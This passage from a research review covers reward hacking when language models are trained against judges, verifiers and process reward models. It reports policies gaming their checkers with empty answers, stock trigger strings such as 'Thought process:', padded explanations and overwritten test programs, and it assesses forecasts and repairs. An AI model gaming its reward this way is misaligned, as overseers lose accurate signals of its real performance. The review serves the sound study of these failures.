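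| | Promised proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Promised proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The forecast was right in all six runs. Guessing between the two triggers would do that well about once in 64 tries. However, the researchers trained a policy only if one trigger had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the other, and in practice the ratio was above two. The test therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the forecast is when the two triggers have similar exposure.

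The researchers also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, after the trigger had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. All six onsets in the two-trigger runs fell inside their predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide. A typical one ran from step 44 to step 153, about a third of the run. All six onsets came earlier than the central estimates.

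The results carried over fairly well to the three other judges. The policy exploited them in five of nine runs. Exposure correctly predicted which trigger it would exploit in all five, while acceptance alone did so in three. An exposure threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs. The exception was a run with general-verifier, where exposure reached 2.74 but no exploitation occurred. The researchers had chosen these judges partly because each accepted at least one trigger fairly often. They left out Qwen3.8-27B because no trigger reached an exposure of even 0.17 with it.

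The evidence for the other two hypotheses is weaker. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, the policy exploited the judge in the run with hard problems but not in the run with easy ones, and the reverse never happened. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause. Exploitation also became more common as the researchers added more of a trigger, from none of 112 cases at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

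### What exposure leaves out

Exposure counts the rewards a trigger earns but doesn't compare them with what ordinary attempts would have earned. On the easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses early in training, so a bracket accepted 63% of the time has no advantage there. Triggers with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on these problems.

The same problem explains the forecast's one wrong choice. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one trigger blocked by a rule, and correctly predicted what the policy would exploit instead in three of them. In the fourth, they predicted the fake system notice based on exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses overall. The policy had almost nothing to gain from the notice, and exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim.

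A second score corrects for this by multiplying a trigger's frequency by its average advantage:

$$\hat p\,\frac{f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong trigger, the average advantage was about 0.09 for the system notice and 0.80 for the claim that the policy ended up exploiting. This score also ranked the right trigger first in all 12 main runs with exploitation and all six two-trigger runs, and it separated exploited triggers from the rest better than exposure did (99.3% compared with 97.4%). It was still wrong in the fourth blocked-trigger run, where it ranked the promised proof first.

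Both scores describe the starting policy, so they can predict which exploit appears first but not which one remains at the end. In three of the two-trigger runs, the other trigger took over between 10 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Each time, the judge accepted the later trigger more often than the first. Once the first trigger fills most of a group, a response gains only if the judge accepts it more often than that trigger, so the judge's acceptance rate matters more. A fixed test of the judge may therefore predict where a collapsed policy ends up better than it predicts how the collapse begins.

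### Rare triggers in longer runs

Rare triggers may still be unsafe, even though unseeded policies exploited nothing in 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier without seeding. But it was a larger model, and by the time the exploitation began, it had written nearly 50 times as many responses as a policy writes in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes how quickly a rare behaviour can spread under other conditions. In its experiments, Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" initially appeared in 1.56% of stories and reached half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" initially appeared in only 0.16% but reached 47.7% by step 100.

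Prime Intellect concludes that no behaviour is too rare to be exploited, and that rarer ones only take longer to spread. Its experiment supports this for a behaviour that appears once in several hundred responses, but Lyu and colleagues' 14 triggers together appeared about once in 9,000. Prime Intellect's reward also detected the word "Tuesday" every time, the story had no other requirements, and the learning rate was 100 times higher. The starting rate for "Tuesday" is uncertain, since all the published rates are multiples of 1 in 640 and this one may reflect a single story.

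Forecasting a long run therefore requires measuring very low frequencies. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each seeded policy, but a trigger that never appeared could still occur up to 7.5 times in 10,000 responses. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried a shortcut on programming problems with known loopholes. It started the model's reasoning with text that made cheating more likely, counted the exploits, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. For the earliest version of the model, this method gave an estimate of about three exploits in a billion responses, while direct sampling found about three in 10,000.

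The estimate failed because most early exploits looked accidental. In one early version of the model, 62.5% of the successful exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so using text about cheating missed the way exploits usually arose. Increases in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common. But the test of this prediction mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models trained on unrelated data, and it used no reinforcement learning.

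### Forecasting from the checker's ranking

Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task where exploitation needed no seeding. Their policies explained why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. A program could check all 124,416 possible requests and find every minimal sufficient reason for any decision. Such a reason is a set of features that settles the decision, but would not if any one of them were removed.

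The true score of an explanation combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is how much of one such reason the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. Apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Late in one run, the model exploited the flawed checker by padding an explanation with features that didn't matter. The explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so its recall was 1 but its precision was 3/8, for a true score of 0.55. The checker gave it a full score because the eight features together were enough to determine the decision.

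To predict such failures, the researchers wrote test explanations whose true scores they knew. Some were accurate, some cited half the reason or every feature, and others gave no reasons, irrelevant ones or the wrong decision. They then took pairs with different true scores and measured how often a checker preferred the worse one. This is its selection error:

$$s = \Pr(\text{prefers the worse}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{scores them equally})$$

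A selection error of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. Ranking matters because GRPO compares responses within a group. The researchers also averaged the checker's score minus the true score. A positive average means the checker is optimistic, and a negative one means it is pessimistic.

Qwen3-4B was trained for 150 steps against several checkers. Its true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from separate runs.

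| Checker | Selection error | Average gap | Steps without signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
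| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| One security rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

### Padding, saturation, dilution and no harm

Padding appeared with both checkers that ignored precision. In the two runs that rewarded any set of features that settled the decision, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other as the true score fell. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem. The starting model already cited more features than it needed, which probably explains why this exploit required no seeding.

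A checker that looked only at the decision caused saturation. Nearly every response stated the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of 150 steps gave no training signal. The policy did not learn to exploit the checker, but it missed the improvement that exact checking produced. It ended at 0.714, close to where it started, while policies trained with the exact checker averaged 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues call the effect of random errors dilution. With 5% of features misread, the policy still improved to 0.821. At 15%, about 80% of explanations contained at least one misread feature, and both policies ended below their starting score. Dilution is a mild name for this damage, which was almost as large as in the padding runs.

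Two kinds of checker caused little or no harm because they still ranked explanations well. A checker missing one security rule scored many explanations too low, but the policies trained with it ended at 0.875 and 0.840. The run with a language model judge ended at 0.865, about the same as the run with the exact checker.

That judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features each explanation cited. Exact code then scored the list, so the judge never decided whether the reasons were correct. Its lists usually agreed with those of the program it replaced. Its selection error was low, at 0.090, so the forecast of no harm was right. This was one run, and it does not show that a judge that compares whole answers would be as safe.

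Judging by the same run, the sign of the gap depends on which responses the test includes. The judge scored the test explanations slightly too low, but it gave the starting policy's own explanations an average of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. That overscoring had led the researchers to expect exploitation.

### How much damage the forecast predicts

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true score with the exact checker minus the final score with the flawed one. They fitted it to

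$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a training signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors appeared to do 2.3 times as much damage.

That difference depends heavily on $u$. Fitting the same published figures to selection error alone reverses the order, giving a constant of about 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The reversal is mainly due to the decision-only run, which had a very high selection error but hardly any signal. Without that run, the optimistic constant is about 1.0. The sign of the gap is more useful for predicting how a checker will fail than how much harm it will do. The forecast also requires a short pilot run to measure the share of steps with a signal, so it can't be made from the checker alone.

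The researchers measured the selection errors for this fit after the original runs had finished, so those runs don't test it as a forecast. Later runs in different software do test it, and the damage in them was much smaller than predicted. The first was predicted to lose 0.311 to padding but lost 0.084, and the decision-only run was predicted to lose 0.389 but lost 0.033. Both of the new series that tested every type of checker again produced padding, saturation, dilution and no harm. Optimistic checkers again had the larger constant, but the ratio, estimated at 3.2, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

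The policy also affected the result. With Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, damage from padding rose from 0.017 to 0.087 after longer preparatory fine-tuning, even though the checker was the same. Selection error cannot predict a difference like this because it doesn't measure the policy.

### Where the two forecasts would disagree

Lyu and colleagues' forecast requires a list of possible triggers, the judge's acceptance rate for each, and many samples from the starting policy. Arunkumar and colleagues' forecast requires test responses with trusted scores and a short pilot. Both depend on someone thinking of the exploit beforehand. Arunkumar and colleagues' test cases included explanations that cited every feature, and without them selection error would have predicted padding less well.

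The forecasts would disagree about a checker that makes only random errors. Exposure could not identify a trigger because there is none, but the checker's selection error would indicate a risk of slower or worse learning. The forecasts would also disagree about the decision-only checker. Padded explanations would have very high exposure, because the policy often wrote them and the checker accepted nearly all of them. But the policy did not exploit the checker, because precise explanations earned the same reward. Lyu and colleagues' second score would correctly be close to zero.

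The two forecasts would disagree in the opposite direction if a judge accepted "{" but the policy almost never wrote it. A selection-error test that included "{" would flag the judge, while exposure would predict a safe run. The exposure forecast was correct for Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs of 300 steps, but Huang and colleagues' much longer run ended in this kind of exploitation. No one has yet compared the two forecasts on the same run.

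*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an audit that measures frequency and acceptance together. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed stronger ones. The counts closely tracked where undeserved rewards went during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). However, they did not indicate that exploitation would grow, probably because the accepted programs had many unrelated mistakes rather than a single trigger. Exposure is most informative when the same response works on many problems. The predictor in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also concerns such repeatable patterns, and combines a trigger's frequency with its conditional advantage.

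### Predicting the effect of training settings

Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so their forecast compares triggers within a run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the onset of cheating changes between runs. Their policies solved programming problems and could cheat by writing their own tests or by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate all changed the onset.

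Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct, cheating or other response to each problem. At each simulated step, it draws a group of responses and updates those chances, accounting for how a reward on one problem affects the others. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would start cheating under eight new settings. Before forecasting, they sampled the larger model's initial responses but did not train it with reinforcement learning.

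The simulator's prediction of the median onset was typically off by 11.3%. Using five real runs to predict another five with the same settings gave an error of 23.5%, because onsets vary a lot by chance. The simulator also predicted which settings would lead to earlier cheating, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

The simulator's accuracy depends on having earlier examples of the exploit. It learns from runs in which a program could identify cheating, and both models trained on problems from the same collection. The simulator can help a developer choose settings when a loophole is known but hard to close. If a new judge had an undiscovered weakness, there would be no earlier runs for the simulator to learn from.

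## Whether repairing the checker prevents collapse

Many papers propose ways to repair a judge that accepts empty answers, but few report what happens when a policy then trains against the repaired judge. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Fine-tuning a judge on known triggers

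Li, Wu and Liu ran the test with the most repetition, using ten random seeds for each setting. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and their judge was Qwen3-30B, which gave one-word verdicts. They used the unmodified judge in half of the runs. For the other half, they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples. They trained it to accept 5,000 reference answers with a short lead-in such as "Therefore", and to reject 5,000 other responses, which included strings known to fool similar models, the same strings inside a plausible sentence, and ordinary wrong answers.

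Each run had 500 steps with 16 responses per step, or 8,000 responses in total. A simple program counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer or a matching number. Li, Wu and Liu called a run collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 responses.

| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, repaired judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, repaired judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
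| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct responses (%) | 15.4 | 19.0 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| Runs ending below 30 words per response | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The repair reduced false positives. If it had made no difference, a split as uneven as eight runs in 20 against none in 20 would occur about 0.3% of the time. The repair also worked on empty responses, an exploit that the fine-tuning had not targeted. These made up 88% of the original judge's false positives, and their number fell from 11,594 to 74.

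But 200 false positives are 2.5% of a run's responses, so "collapse" includes some mild cases. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 275 and 236 false positives. About four in five of their rewards went to correct answers, and the policies were still writing 34 to 40 words per response at the end. The third run had 5,629 false positives and ended with empty responses. It accounts for 85% of the false positives on GSM8K, so the medians are a better summary than the means.

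The repair was less successful at keeping the policy working. Three of the 20 policies trained with the repaired judge still ended up writing very short responses. One, trained on GSM8K, stopped writing altogether, although the judge had wrongly accepted only 68 of its responses. Judged by false positives alone, this run did not collapse, but the policy could no longer solve problems.

Even with the original judge, undeserved reward may not have been the only cause of collapse. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149 and had switched to empty responses by about step 170. If all its later responses were empty, there were about 5,300 of them, and the judge accepted only 200, or about 4%. Real attempts were correct more often than that on average. Training with groups of four responses and a fairly high learning rate is noisy, so some of these policies may have started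 giving empty responses partly by chance and then had no training signal to return to real attempts.

### What ten seeds and a small policy can establish

Ten seeds are enough to show that this repair reduced false positives in this setup, but not that collapse has become rare. If none of $n$ independent runs collapses, the highest collapse rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

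This is 26% for ten runs. For 20 it is 14%, assuming that the rate is the same on both datasets.

Each run was also tiny, with only 8,000 responses. That is slightly fewer than in a single step of Huang and colleagues' training, where the fine-tuned verifier resisted exploitation for about 450 steps. An exploit that a policy finds only after millions of attempts would not have appeared in these runs with either judge.

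Li, Wu and Liu also did not run the control of training a policy against a judge fine-tuned only on ordinary right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how much training on known triggers contributed to the protection. Ordinary verification training may provide much of it, since the discriminative verifier xVerify remained reliable in Huang and colleagues' run without special training on triggers.

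It is also unclear whether the repaired judge had become too strict. It accepted 99.9% of correct answers in a separate test, but those were copies of the reference answer with a lead-in. A judge could pass that test and still reject an equivalent answer in a different form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. Policies trained with the repaired judge did give more correct responses, but partly because fewer of them stopped answering.

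The repaired judge could still be fooled by new triggers. At least one of 3,954 strings absent from its training data fooled it on 10.25% of questions. The rate was 19% on GSM8K, 13% on MATH and 1% on questions from many subjects. Any single string would have succeeded less often, and the small policy evidently did not learn to use one, though a larger policy or a longer run might.

Fine-tuning on triggers can even make a judge worse. Before repair, Omni-Judge, a specialised verifier based on Llama 3, accepted at least one unfamiliar string on 30.4% of questions. After fine-tuning with 50 known triggers, most of them of two types, it did so on 99.9%. Fine-tuning with a more balanced selection lowered the rate to 10.0%. These figures come from fixed tests, with one fine-tuned judge per selection, but they give good reason to test a repaired judge on triggers that were not used to fine-tune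 it.

### A larger policy and other verifiers

Li, Wu and Liu also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the original Qwen3-30B judge. The three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, too few to count as a collapse. Some of these may have been correct answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognize. They did not repeat the runs with the repaired judge, so there is no direct evidence that the repair helps a policy of this size. A stronger policy benefits less from exploiting a judge, but its mistakes are more likely to look like real solutions. Most of the few false positives left after the repair were mistakes of this kind.

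All five runs of the small policy collapsed with general-verifier as the judge. About half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier often supplied one in its reasoning and then approved it.

This failure is surprising because general-verifier had looked safe in earlier tests. In Li, Wu and Liu's fixed tests, strings that fooled other judges worked on less than 4% of its questions, and in Huang and colleagues' run on DeepScaleR, its reward stayed close to the oracle's. In that run, it received only an extracted final answer, after rules had checked it. When it failed, it apparently received whole responses, including unfinished ones. No one has reported a training run with a repaired version.

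A comparison with Omni-Judge was inconclusive for the opposite reason. The policy did not collapse with the original judge or with either of two repaired versions. The small policy never wrote the strings that Omni-Judge was vulnerable to. Training can show that a repair prevents collapse only if the policy collapses with the unrepaired judge under the same conditions.

### Repairs tested only on fixed responses

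After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues built a more resistant judge called Master-RM. They took 20,000 questions from the training data for Su and colleagues' verifier, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences usually announce a solution without giving one, for example by saying what "we need to find". They labelled these sentences all as incorrect, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

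According to Gupta and Joshi, the repair reduced false positives on the ten empty responses to about 0.1%. Some false positives remained on NaturalReasoning, where the larger version accepted a comma on 5.1% of questions. The repair did not make the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading, since the smaller version still agreed closely with humans (Cohen's kappa 0.90).

The smaller Master-RM and Su and colleagues' verifier share a base model and 160,000 training examples, so comparing them shows roughly what the truncated responses added. On NaturalReasoning, Su and colleagues' verifier accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, and Master-RM accepted it 2.0% of the time. However, Su and colleagues' verifier already rejected nearly all the empty responses, so most of the improvement over the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model came from training on real answers.

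Master-RM is a promising candidate, but its performance in training is unknown. Zhao and colleagues did not report repeating the collapsed run with it as the judge, which would have been the natural test. Gupta and Joshi list it as tested only offline, and no later training run with it appears to have been published. Li, Wu and Liu tested it on a much larger set of strings. At least one string succeeded on 9.6% of MATH questions when it replaced the whole response, but none succeeded when added to a wrong solution.

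Other proposals are at the same stage. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker (testing it on many unusual inputs) and tightening it before training. Its experiments used search and a simple table-based form of reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi also report that no one has tested combinations of judges in reinforcement learning. Combining judges may help less than it seems because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

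### Updating the verifier during training

A verifier can also be trained alongside the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed verifier with one updated at every step. Both started as VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, then outputs a score between 0 and 1 without written reasoning.

Each step begins with an ordinary GRPO update, using the verifier's scores as rewards. The system then makes new training pairs for the verifier. It picks a response that a rule-based checker accepts, has a small language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and uses the rules to confirm that the new answer is wrong. The verifier's update reduces the loss

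$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the verifier's raw score and $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the correct response scores far above the altered one. Rules suit this job because they rarely accept a wrong answer.

The researchers trained two small policies on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

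| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rules alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated VerifyRM | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports an average of 38.9 for the Qwen policy trained with the verifier held fixed, but the five scores beside it average 29.2. Both are far below the starting point. In that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy on MATH-500 fell. With the updated verifier, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

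The fixed runs are strong evidence that a verifier isn't safe just because it doesn't write out its reasoning. VerifyRM is discriminative, like xVerify, and both policies did badly against it. VerifyRM was also more accurate than xVerify on ordinary responses. Hong and colleagues measured 89.4% accuracy for VerifyRM and 82.2% for xVerify-3B on the mathematics part of Yan and colleagues' benchmark.

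It is less clear why updating helped. The new pairs contained correct solutions and altered copies of them, not the outputs that had earned undeserved rewards, which the paper doesn't describe. The verifier's accuracy on the benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The updates may have taught it to give more weight to the final answer, or its scores may have kept changing before the policy could converge on one exploit. Training a verifier on the same kind of pairs beforehand and then freezing it would help distinguish these explanations.

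The method improved on rules by only about half a point for each policy, with one reported result per setting. It also needs rules to identify correct responses. In subjects where the rules do this well, they can supply the reward themselves with almost the same result. Developers most need a model-based verifier in subjects where the rules rarely identify a correct answer, but there the updates have few correct responses to use.

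### Adjusting the reward instead of the checker

Another kind of repair leaves the checker alone and corrects its rewards for known error rates. Solving the earlier formula for the expected reward gives

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

If a checker has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correcting for these errors gives an accepted response a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. If the errors are random, the corrected rewards equal the true reward on average. Training systems have to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

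A related method needs only the false negative rate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, where a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the policy scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. But no one has tested these methods against an exploitable false positive, and the formula suggests they would fail, because an accepted empty answer would still receive the same reward as a correct one.

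The survey also describes an experiment that adjusted rewards using the policy's internal activity. The policy, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that tested its code. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal representations associated with taking shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of responses that showed the pattern strongly. The share of responses that exploited the loophole fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

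### Making the judge wait for a hard check

Some requirements are simple enough for a program to check exactly. A gate uses such a check to decide whether the judge's score counts at all:

$$r = h + w\,j \ \text{ if } h > 0, \qquad r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $h$ is the reward from the hard checks, $j$ is the judge's score and $w$ is the weight on that score. By contrast, the rules in a hybrid verifier can accept an answer but not veto one.

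In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend a gate after a training run without one went wrong. They were training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write small software tools, each with a Python function and a description of how other models should call it. A program checked that the function and description matched. A larger Qwen3 model judged the tool's quality, and the researchers added half of its score to the reward.

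The share of tools that failed the program's check fell from 34.9% to 2.6% over the first five steps, then rose to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. The failing tools' descriptions often named a function that did not exist in the code. Tam and colleagues attribute the rise to mismatched penalties, since the program gave such a tool no credit while the judge only halved its score. In their example, a broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 would still earn 0.2, so training would reinforce it if the rest of its group earned less.

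The reasoning is sound, but the run is weak evidence for it. The judge's average score fell from 0.722 to 0.453 over the same two steps, so the policy was not earning more reward for broken tools. According to another part of the paper, the system stopped failed attempts before they reached the judge. If so, those attempts could not have earned the extra 0.2, and the judge could have contributed only indirectly, by rewarding a style of code in which mismatches were more likely.

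Tam and colleagues don't report a comparison of runs with and without the gate. Their final system is also only partly gated, because the judge's score is a separate reward that is only halved when the code and description disagree. Removing the judge still lowered accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8%. The evidence for Froger and colleagues' style check for Gaia2 has a similar gap.

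In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a stricter hard check worked in training on logic problems. The policy was supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the original checker tested only the predicted labels, so the policy could list labels without finding a rule. By step 500, the training reward from that checker was well above a more trusted score. With a checker designed to close this loophole, the gap stayed near zero.

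For answer checking, a gate could require a complete final answer before the judge sees the response. That would stop empty responses and those that say only "Thought Process:", and probably also the unfinished solutions that general-verifier completed itself. It would not stop vague answers such as "a correct number between 0 and 10", which Zhipu's policy gave.

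## Checkers that grade reasoning steps or rubric items

Some developers base rewards on reasoning steps or rubric items instead of a match with a reference answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, usually without seeing the right answer. A rubric judge, like those that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues compared, checks a response against a list of criteria.

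An answer checker that makes no mistakes rewards only right answers. But a process reward model or rubric judge can score every step or rubric item correctly and still reward a bad response, because the scores may leave out something that matters, such as whether the solution reaches an answer.

### How step scores become one reward

A PRM reads the question and the steps so far and gives step $i$ a score $r_i$. To train a policy, developers usually reduce the $n$ step scores to one reward, such as the last score, the lowest score, the product or the sum.

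Whether the reward multiplies or adds the step scores affects how many steps the policy writes. Suppose every step scores 0.95. With multiplication, one step gives a reward of 0.95 and ten steps give 0.60, so the policy gains by writing fewer steps. With addition, ten steps give 9.5, so it gains by writing more steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on step scores and found that training with the sum of those scores collapsed almost immediately. In one example, a solution began with three steps of general thinking, which scored well. Six steps of working followed, several of them wrong. The update made the opening more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the policy learned to write the thinking and leave out the solution.

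Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing, so extra steps can't add reward. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with rule-based rewards, with 30% as many training steps. But a policy can avoid a low minimum by writing only one safe step, or none.

An agent that makes many tool calls can fail in a similar way. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on a mix of process and outcome rewards. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

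### Elaborate mistakes and one empty sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, with PRM scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the reward was the last step's score. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

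With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had settled on a single response, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Zhao and colleagues' policy had used almost the same sentence against an answer checker, which was plainly mistaken to accept it because it matched no reference answer. The sentence does meet the Qwen PRM's criterion, however, because it contains no errors and the reward required only that.

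AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size, so the low accuracy doesn't show that the PRMs destroyed an ability. Because real attempts almost never succeeded, nearly any trick could have become common.

To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that rewording removed was

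$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems had barely changed, so the PRM seems to have favoured wrong content as well as a particular style.

Little in the fixed tests had predicted either result. Rewording ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. The researchers also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.287 to 0.245. The Qwen PRM looked much safer on this test, yet the policy exploited it faster and more completely. The test kept the flawed solution, so its worst step still set the score, whereas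 the policy left the solution out. Li, Wu and Liu's fixed tests of answer checkers had shown the same difference.

### The same data with different labels

A PRM's training labels also affect how a policy exploits it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same collection of worked solutions. The supervised PRM learned from human labels that marked the first wrong step. The unsupervised PRM used no labels. It learned to pick the error position that the original language model found most plausible. For an error at step $j$, the plausibility is

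$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ is the probability that the language model puts a plus sign after step $t$, and $p_j^-$ the probability that it puts a minus sign after step $j$. The language model scored about 13 solutions together, so each one gave it context for judging the next.

The researchers then used Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule to train three policies on mathematics problems. They ran each setting with three random seeds for up to 532 iterations.

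| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty responses from about iteration 30 | One short opening step from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 iterations | No exploitation seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No exploitation seen |

Under the supervised PRM, the policies ended up writing little more than line breaks, which earned a reward of about 0.65. Under the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a correct first step and stopped. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it set up the two possible equations without solving either, and earned 0.99.

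An empty response worth 0.65 could earn more reward than attempts at a solution, even for a policy that can solve most of its problems, because a PRM can score a correct solution much lower than 1 if one step looks doubtful. With an accurate answer checker, every correct solution would earn 1 and the empty response would lose. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave low scores to many correct solutions of hard problems. A capable policy can therefore be at risk from a PRM even when a trigger that fools an answer checker equally often would not spread.

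Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM to separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method. They used the same method as for the supervised PRM, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this third PRM by writing its whole solution as a single long step. The final answer in the published example is correct, so the policy avoided step-by-step grading while still solving the problem. The result suggests that the labels determined the type of exploit, but it doesn't explain why human labels led to a PRM that rewarded blank responses.

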